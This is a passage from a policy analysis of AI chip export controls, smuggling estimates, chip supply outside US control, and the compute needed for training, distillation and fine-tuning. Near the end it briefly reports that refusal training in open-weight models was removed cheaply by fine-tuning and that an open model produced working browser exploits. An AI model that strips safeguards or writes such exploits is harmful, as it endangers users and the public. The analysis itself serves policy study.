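Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Chang has not appeared in court and that Super Micro says an independent review found its current senior managers had not known of the alleged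 scheme.

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but not that Liaw or Chang took part or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

### The Megaspeed affair

The case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, is much weaker so far. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

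The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The 17 November 2026 statement announces no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

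On 23 November BIS finally put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any occurred. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former official Chris McGuire objected that BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends such a ban to foreign-made goods. BIS answered that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS is probably right about advanced chips, because the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule already covers them. The omission may still matter for weaker chips, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* calls it a potential loophole.

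The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, which then handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The delay was longer than the 90 days that 32,000 H100s would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

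### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from court papers, press investigations and online advertisements. CNAS (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried.

That now looks too low. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave stock levels averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They also combined press reports with a statistical model to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in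 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025), with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 in two ways. One starts from resale inside China and, like the CNAS model, multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI considered it likely that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives a total of under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

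The other estimate starts from known allegations of diversion, which add up to chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI discounts this for claims that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on that guess. If half of the alleged computing power, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, reached China, the true total would be 564,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.4 million at 10%, and 176,000 at 80%.

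The published estimates are easiest to compare in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. The ranges in brackets are Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
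| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's total uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the diversion estimate would need to come down. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, 189,000 H100-equivalents, is a large amount of smuggling.

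### What would change under a deal

All these figures describe smuggling into China, which has many rich technology companies, nearby intermediaries and no law against selling the chips once they arrive. Smugglers can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Demand also rises when the US tightens its export rules. After it restricted another type of chip in April 2025, smugglers brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

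A US–China deal could remove most of the demand for smuggled chips by letting China buy American chips legally. China could also make unauthorised sales a crime and have its police pursue the brokers, many of whom now work openly.

But smugglers' methods would still work for other customers, and some chips might flow out of China. A cap on training could leave Chinese companies with accelerators they no longer needed, including smuggled ones that appear in no official register. A broker who used to bring servers into Shenzhen could offer to take them out. If the buyer was a foreign government, its customs officers could let the shipment in.

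An outsider would also need far fewer chips than China has been buying. By Epoch AI's conversion, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment are equivalent to roughly 29,000 H100s, nearly enough for the 32,000-chip run. If the allegation is true, one smuggling network moved the servers in about three weeks.

The table can be used to estimate how much the two governments would have to reduce diversion. It shows how long a single outsider would take to collect enough chips for a 90-day training run at California's threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, and at MIRI's proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. It starts from Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 and assumes, for now, that the outsider could buy everything smugglers moved.

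| Diversion under the deal | H100-equivalents a year | Time to collect 32,000 (10²⁶ FLOP) | Time to collect 320 (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | 480,000 | 24 days | 6 hours |
| Down 90% | 48,000 | 8 months | 2 days |
| Down 99% | 4,800 | 6 years 8 months | 24 days |
| Down 99.9% | 480 | 67 years | 8 months |

No outsider would get all the smuggled chips. One that got a tenth of them would face the times one row further down the table. But it wouldn't have to wait for all 32,000 chips, because 4,800 could finish the larger run in 600 days if they worked as efficiently. The chips would also need a fast network and matching servers, which are harder to arrange for chips bought from many small sellers than for a bulk order like those in the Super Micro case.

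With the higher cap, a 99% reduction would delay a smuggler's customer by years, and even a 90% reduction would help if several buyers were competing for what was left. Supply controls alone seem unable to enforce the lower cap, because an outsider could get 320 chips from a single dishonest reseller and, if it wanted them badly, could easily pay double the usual $10 million.

### Finding the chips

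#### Location checks

Some chips can now help show where they are. The chip sends a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place, and the server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from less than 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the reply arrive late but not early, and can fake it only by getting the chip's secret key.

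Nvidia has software that indicates which country a chip is in, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and Nvidia says it can't use the software to switch a chip off. The experts Tang and Tran consulted described early versions as accurate to a few hundred miles, too coarse to tell Singapore from the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. They still thought the location checks would help officials decide where to look, since a chip that stops responding or turns up in the wrong region deserves attention.

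Location checks would work better against smuggling into China than against violations by many countries outside a US–China deal. If Chile lawfully bought chips for a national data centre and then used them to break the cap, the checks would correctly show every chip in Chile. They would also miss a secret change of ownership.

China might object to tracking features in chips as well. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American calls for such features. In a joint scheme, Chinese engineers would probably have to examine the software and share control of the servers that carry out the checks.

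#### Inspections

Human inspectors can check who owns and uses the chips, but they need a more reliable way to identify them than serial-number stickers. One broker in Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit and confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. The visit did not prevent the sale, and a buyer can still move chips after they pass an inspection. Inspectors could detect dummy equipment by making the servers run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time, and could detect later removals by returning unannounced.

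This takes people, and BIS doesn't have many. In 2023 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, with one in Singapore covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The United States and China could share the work under a deal, but neither could send inspectors into a country that refused to admit them. CSIS proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies that report to BIS, which would reduce the need for visits to check on new sales.

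#### Electricity and heat

A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws about 45 megawatts, and satellites with infrared cameras may detect the heat from a site that size. A cluster of 320 draws about 450 kilowatts, less than a large hospital. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, a large open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts.

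Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Monitoring power use would be more useful for finding a large undeclared data centre than for proving that anyone had broken the cap.

#### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Congress had not passed the bill by 1 December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised language from it and several related bills, hoping to attach some of it to the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker of the House and the chamber's Democratic leader both supported adding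 chip restrictions, so some may well pass. Meanwhile, Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

One of the other bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, could make a deal harder. Lau and colleagues say its latest version would permanently bar China from buying the best AI chips or using them remotely. Congress would then have to repeal part of the law before the United States could offer those chips in return for Chinese help against smugglers.

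### Chips already sold

A supplier can attach conditions to a new chip because the buyer doesn't have it yet. The supplier can register the chip, demand inspections and build in technical safeguards. The owner of an H100 from 2023 has already paid and may have promised only to obey export law. The chip may have changed hands since then, and the supplier's records may show only the first buyer.

Safeguards are also hard to add to existing chips. An H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would have to be built into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would need another four years to become common enough. A deal signed in 2027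 might therefore have to work without such meters until between 2032 and 2035.

The stock of older chips is already large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million in April 2026. If 18% of this computing power is outside the United States and China, as the customs estimates suggest, the rest of the world has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of them would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and fewer than one in ten thousand would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

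Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold so far would make up only 16% of the world's AI computing power in two years. But the 3.6 million H100-equivalents now outside the US and China would still be there, apart from those that had broken down. A cap on training might also slow the sale of new chips that could carry better safeguards.

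The two governments could try to bring old chips under control by offering repairs and software updates only to owners who registered them. Large cloud companies would probably agree, since they depend on that support and want to buy the next generation of chips. But someone with 400 unregistered H100s could do without the repairs by using 320 of them and keeping the rest for spare parts.

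## Chips made outside the controls

Smuggled chips and old chips both originate in the controlled supply chain. An outsider might also get chips from a factory that neither Washington nor its allies can order to stop, and jailing smugglers or waiting for old machines to wear out would not end that supply.

Whether such a factory could replace the controlled supply depends on how fast its chips are, how many it can make, and how many years it needs to reach that speed and volume. Most published comparisons are with Nvidia, because they are meant to assess whether China can win a race. But a training cap is a fixed target, so an outsider could be far behind Nvidia and still break it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days. An outsider whose chips are half as fast as H100s would need 64,000 of them, with more electricity and a bigger network.

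A country can also design a chip at home without making it there. If TSMC makes the chip and a Korean company supplies the memory, the country no longer depends on Nvidia, but it still depends on those two companies. A country that builds its own factory no longer needs TSMC, but it does need machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and no country makes all of those machines itself.

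### What Huawei can make

China is the only large source of accelerators outside American control. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, which together would equal about 880,000 H100s. The table breaks that total down by the memory each chip uses. The last column applies Epoch AI's conversion method to its estimates of chip numbers.

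| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The second row probably won't last. Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. TSMC also made many of the 910C's logic chips, which Huawei obtained through the Sophgo deception.

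Other estimates are lower. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s. That is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s, since a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s by the American performance measure. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's computing capacity at less than 1% of its American competitors', but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

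Forecasters have also underestimated Huawei. American officials thought it could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a "very aggressive" assumption of 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now believes Huawei made about that many. The paper's conclusion still holds, because even with 800,000 chips Huawei would have had only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. But the country that wanted 20,000 accelerators would have needed a fortieth of Huawei's output, rather than the tenth implied by the American officials' estimate.

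### What holds Huawei back

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make its logic chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030.

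Defects make big chips especially expensive. If 70% of a phone chip measuring 137 square millimetres come out usable, and defects fall evenly across the wafer, the usable share of a chip with area *A* is

0.7^(*A*/137).

That gives 35% for a chip of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. The 70% is only Epoch AI's assumption, but the calculation may explain why Huawei went from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to two of about 400 each in the 950.

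But SMIC may no longer be the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Other designers want those wafers too. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

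Memory is scarcer. The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, still struggles to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reliably, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They estimate that 35% of its memory chips are good enough to stack and that 70% of the stacking and packaging then succeeds, which leaves about a quarter of the possible output. CXMT also has a commercial reason to prefer ordinary memory, which fits more than three times as many bits on a wafer and earns a better margin. At the end of 2025 it was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and his co-authors expect that to reach 100,000 by 2028, partly because they assume the government will insist on it.

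Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. These figures are small compared with Nvidia's, but 32,000 H100s would be about 3% of the 2028 figure and well under 1% of the 2030 figure.

### How many chips China exports

China currently exports very few AI chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists in September that the company couldn't meet demand even in China and was supplying "quite limited" volumes to several countries that wanted the chips badly, according to the company's summary of the session (Huawei, 2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that Huawei has explored markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and that it raised the price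 of the 950DT by 60% because components were short.

A country that wanted to break the cap with Ascends would mostly need the 950DT, since Huawei built the 950PR for running models rather than training them. It would need about 64,000, a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects this year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 for a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, so Beijing would have to take the chips away from Chinese laboratories. It might do that for a close partner, but probably not for every country that asked. Breaking MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 640 chips, too few for their loss to matter to Chinese laboratories.

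Huawei would have one advantage over a smuggler, because it sells the network as well as the chips. Its new system links up to 8,192 Ascends. Its software is weaker than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on site, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Xu says that tests of training on the 950DT have gone well and that large-scale supply will start around the end of the year. Until outside laboratories confirm the test results, a buyer should probably allow for more than 64,000 chips.

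### Why Beijing discourages the H200

China has been reluctant to buy American accelerators, which seems odd if it is short of them. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. After Washington dropped its presumption of denial for H200 export licenses in January 2026, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could follow. By May, however, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) was describing China's response as lukewarm. Beijing was making its technology companies use more Chinese chips and was reportedly considering limits on imports.

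The quantities on offer were large. A House committee said that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline of 19 November listed by CFR. If they were all H200s, they would match Huawei's entire output for 2026. (An approval isn't a delivery, and Chinese buyers may never take many of them.)

Imports don't reduce Huawei's sales today, because it can already sell every chip it makes, but they do reduce the feedback it gets from users. Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding customers found its faults, and Chinese laboratories that train on H200s won't find the faults in Huawei's software. SMIC and CXMT also have to commit money to factories years before the chips come out, which is easier if the government has promised them a market. Xu's case for self-supply was that "Even though our chips may be less advanced,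 at least their supply is assured." Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whom the House committee quotes, said that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". On that view, Beijing should buy enough American chips to keep its best laboratories competitive and leave the rest of the market to Chinese suppliers, which is roughly what it seems to be doing.

If the United States offered China American chips in return for help with a deal, China would probably still want them. But it wouldn't close its own chip factories to get them, and the offer will be worth less each year that those factories improve.

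If China joined and honoured a deal that explicitly restricted exports of Huawei's Ascend chips, outsiders would lose this source, except for smuggled chips. The deal would need that restriction because Chinese laboratories that had given up their largest training runs and could buy from Nvidia would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei would finally have chips to spare for customers abroad.

If China stayed out, anyone the United States refused could order chips from Huawei instead. Huawei's waiting list is long in 2026, and the high cap might hold for a few years simply because Huawei has so few chips to sell. It would be unwise to rely on that shortage lasting until 2030.

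### Japan, South Korea, India and Europe

No other country has a supply like China's, but several governments are paying for parts of one.

The most ambitious factory is in Japan, where Rapidus, a company set up in 2022 by the government and a group of large Japanese companies, is building a plant in Hokkaido for 2-nanometre chips. It aims to start mass production in 2027, using a process licensed from IBM and ASML's EUV machines. It would have to get memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, since Japan's last big DRAM maker went bankrupt in 2012 and now belongs to Micron. Rapidus has never made chips for a customer, and a new foundry usually takes a few years to raise its yields, so it seems more likely to produce accelerators in quantity around 2030 than in 2027.

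South Korea can already supply nearly everything needed to make AI chips. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, has designed an accelerator that on paper is about as fast as an H100, and Samsung manufactures it and supplies the memory. The chip is meant for running models, but a Korean company could adapt the design for training in two or three years. South Korea relies on foreign suppliers only for chipmaking machines and design software, which come from ASML, Tokyo Electron and American companies. Samsung already has the machines in its factories, so Washington's leverage over Samsung is similar to its leverage over TSMC.

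India is much further from making advanced accelerators. Tata is building a factory in Gujarat with Powerchip, a Taiwanese company that provides the manufacturing process. The factory will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, for cars and appliances. In early 2025 the technology minister hoped for an Indian-designed AI processor within three to five years, but a foreign foundry would have to make it and a foreign company would have to supply the HBM. It would be surprising if India had a factory for advanced accelerators before the mid-2030s.

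Europe has ASML but little advanced manufacturing of its own. TSMC makes SiPearl's Rhea1, the processor that the European Union sponsored for its supercomputers, and Samsung supplies the memory. Intel's large advanced factory in Ireland is under American control, and Intel cancelled another in Magdeburg in 2025. The main new plant is in Dresden, where TSMC, which owns 70% of the plant, and three European companies plan to start production in 2027 at 28 to 12 nanometres.

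Twelve-nanometre technology is old but can still make useful AI training chips. TSMC used it to make Nvidia's V100, a leading training chip of 2017, which has about an eighth of the H100's speed. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take some 250,000 V100s. Each wafer has room for about 60, so if half of them work, the run needs around 8,000 wafers. The Dresden plant should eventually process 40,000 a month. The chips alone would draw about 75 megawatts, over three times as much as 32,000 H100s, and linking that many would be very difficult. The project would make little commercial sense, but a government that cared enough could afford it. Memory would be the hardest part to find, because the V100 also uses HBM.

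A European designer starting now might have such a chip around 2030, but it would count as a European supply only if TSMC agreed to make it.

### Do controls hasten self-sufficiency?

A common objection to chip controls is that they give the target country a reason to make its own chips. ORF Middle East says that Chinese laboratories were turning to domestic chips by early 2026, and that the substitution "had begun driving itself" until American licences for the H200 interrupted it. Huawei's own data show its Ascend chips overtaking Nvidia's in the Chinese market. The controls also seem to have focused the Chinese government's efforts. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a single senior official, Ding Xuexiang, now oversees both the central science commission and the group that steers research money to "bottleneck technologies".

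China already wanted its own chips before the controls. It set out that aim in its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan, and the city of Hefei helped found CXMT a year later. South China Morning Post's *How Huawei’s silicon strategy defies US sanctions to advance China’s AI ambitions* (2025) recounts that Huawei unveiled its first Ascend 910 about three months after the United States blacklisted the company in 2019. Chips take years to design, so the blacklisting can't have prompted Huawei to develop that chip.

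Huawei's share of the Chinese market is also weak evidence that controls speed up substitution, because that share rises when Washington keeps Nvidia out, even if Huawei makes no more chips. What Chinese factories can produce is a better test, and the controls have clearly limited it. China still has no substitute for EUV machines, and it is short of HBM two years after the controls on foreign supplies. Controls seem to make the target country try harder to replace foreign technology while denying it the equipment to do so. For the most difficult layers of the supply chain, the lack of equipment has had the larger effect so far.

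The exceptions are where the controls left gaps or Chinese companies had warning. These companies spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024, much of it on machines that were still legal to sell to China, and the HBM stockpile kept Huawei's production going for well over a year. Huawei also plans to make up for SMIC's coarse patterns by stacking logic chips, starting with phones this year and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Most of the bonding equipment for this is uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding equipment, made 45% of its sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. Long public negotiations over a two-party deal would give outsiders the same kind of warning.

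It is harder to say how other countries would react, because none of them resembles China. The city of Hefei put up about 80% of the money for CXMT's first phase, and the company lost money for almost a decade before its first annual profit in 2025. CXMT also started with patents and engineers from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Few governments would accept losses for that long, and most would not have a similar company to draw on.

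### How long the controls would hold

A capable, fairly rich country might start working on its own chip supply on the day the United States and China sign. These are rough estimates, based on the cases above, of how long it would take before it could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What the country does | Years needed | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Buys Ascends | About 1 | China |
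| Designs a chip for TSMC or Samsung to make | 3–4 | Taiwan or South Korea, the memory companies, and the United States through its rule on foreign factories |
| Builds a factory with foreign machines | 7–10 | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States and the memory companies |
| Builds a factory and the machines for it | More than 15 | Nobody |

The estimate in the third row is Rapidus's five years from founding to planned production, plus a few more to improve yields and increase volume. IBM and ASML helped Rapidus throughout, so the last row applies to a country they refuse to help. That row is based on China, which announced its plan in 2015 and still buys most of its critical machines abroad. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

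If China takes part and the allied suppliers cooperate, control of new chips could probably protect a five-year pause at this cap, and perhaps a ten-year one. It would be less likely to protect a pause lasting the decades that MIRI's researchers have in mind. Their lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also be harder to protect, because reaching it would take only about 2,500 chips like the V100, or some 80 wafers. A country with a 12-nanometre production line could make those as a trial batch, so most of the delay would be the three or four years needed to design the chip.

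Some countries also already have EUV machines. Rapidus has some, and Samsung and TSMC have many. Toolmakers could only withhold parts and repairs from these companies, and China's experience suggests that this works slowly. The House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories kept making 7-nanometre chips by upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components, using engineers hired from other companies. Nobody has yet had to keep EUV machines running without ASML, but doing so would be much harder.

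## What can be done with little computing power

Keeping a country short of chips helps only if the work the deal forbids needs a lot of them. This is the argument's fifth premise, need, and it holds much better for some kinds of work than for others. Training a frontier model takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing as training one that matches last year's best. Training a model to match last year's best in turn takes thousands of times as much as altering an already published model.

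### Four activities and their cost

On the earlier assumptions, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A group of chips therefore delivers

FLOP = number of H100s × 4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds.

The November rule lets a foreign data centre rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. In 30 days these would deliver 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and they would pass 10²⁴, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for any training run, after 39 days. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft leaves unregistered, would pass 10²², the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days. They would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. (MIRI's figure of two years rests on more optimistic assumptions about their speed.)

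The table shows the same calculation for four activities, assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour. The FLOP figures in the first two rows are estimates by Epoch AI, which marks those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Activity | FLOP | H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model (GPT-5, Grok 4) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 21,000 to 160,000 for 90 days | $140 million to $1 billion |
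| Training a model of last year's quality (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5) | 4 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 to 1,900 for 90 days | $8 million to $12 million |
| Fine-tuning a mid-sized open-weight model | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1 for 22 days | $1,600 |
| Running one of the largest open-weight models | Depends on use | 16 | $48 an hour |

If these estimates are roughly right, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 but not GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much computing power as MIRI's cap allows, but a group with 320 H100s could repeat its training in about a year.

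The first two rows differ much more in computing than in ability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about 11 times as much computing. Grok 4 scored 147 with about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

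INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. By the American performance measure, they equal about 5,200 H100s, which could deliver 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is a thirtieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, so Tan is right about the very largest models, but it would be enough to train DeepSeek-R1 four times.

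### Altering a published model

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did so to Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest open-weight chat model, with a single graphics chip and less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two sets of test questions, and it kept its general abilities. The safeguards of open models are still easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

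Removing a model's refusals only exposes abilities it already has, and adding a dangerous ability is harder. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI had some incentive to reach this finding because it wanted to publish the weights. A later team with better methods might also make the model more capable.

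A cheap way to add ability is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters therefore takes

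6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is the fine-tuning run in the table. R1 also has to write the answers, but that takes less computing than a second run of this size would, if the chips work reasonably efficiently. The whole job stays far below 10²² FLOP, so even MIRI's draft would not require anyone to ask permission for its size.

The distilled model did well, solving 73% of the problems from a hard school mathematics contest, against 80% for R1, and correctly answering 62% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 72% for R1. Much smaller distilled models did much worse. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29% on the mathematics problems and 34% on the science questions. Guessing alone would score about 25% on the science questions, which are multiple choice.

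Distillation can also involve far more data. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Training a model that, like R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token on that much data would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do it in about 40 days.

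Epoch AI doubts that distillation can bring a developer to the frontier. Distilled models tend to do better on popular tests than in general use, and strong reasoning usually also requires reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, so this estimate is less reassuring if the deal is meant to prevent one dangerous skill.

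A company with a closed model can fight distillation by closing suspicious accounts or reserving its best model for trusted customers. The United States and China could require their own companies to take such measures, which would not depend on controlling chips. No similar measure works when the stronger model is open, because the developer of the student model can run the stronger one privately.

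### Running a model, and copying it

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, and 16, the number in two standard servers, can run it. MIRI's draft would not require a group of 16 to be registered.

Someone with a small number of chips can do serious damage if the model is good enough. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update. At the assumed rental price, $1,000 rents 16 H100s for about 21 hours.

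Supply controls can't take back a model like this, because they only restrict future deliveries of chips, and copying a file doesn't require new chips. Nobody knows how many people have downloaded a popular set of weights, and a copy on a disconnected hard drive can't be detected remotely. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, classes the release of dangerous weights as almost impossible to reverse. If a company had shared the weights with only a few partners, the police might be able to stop them from spreading further, but the partners couldn't prove that they had deleted every copy.

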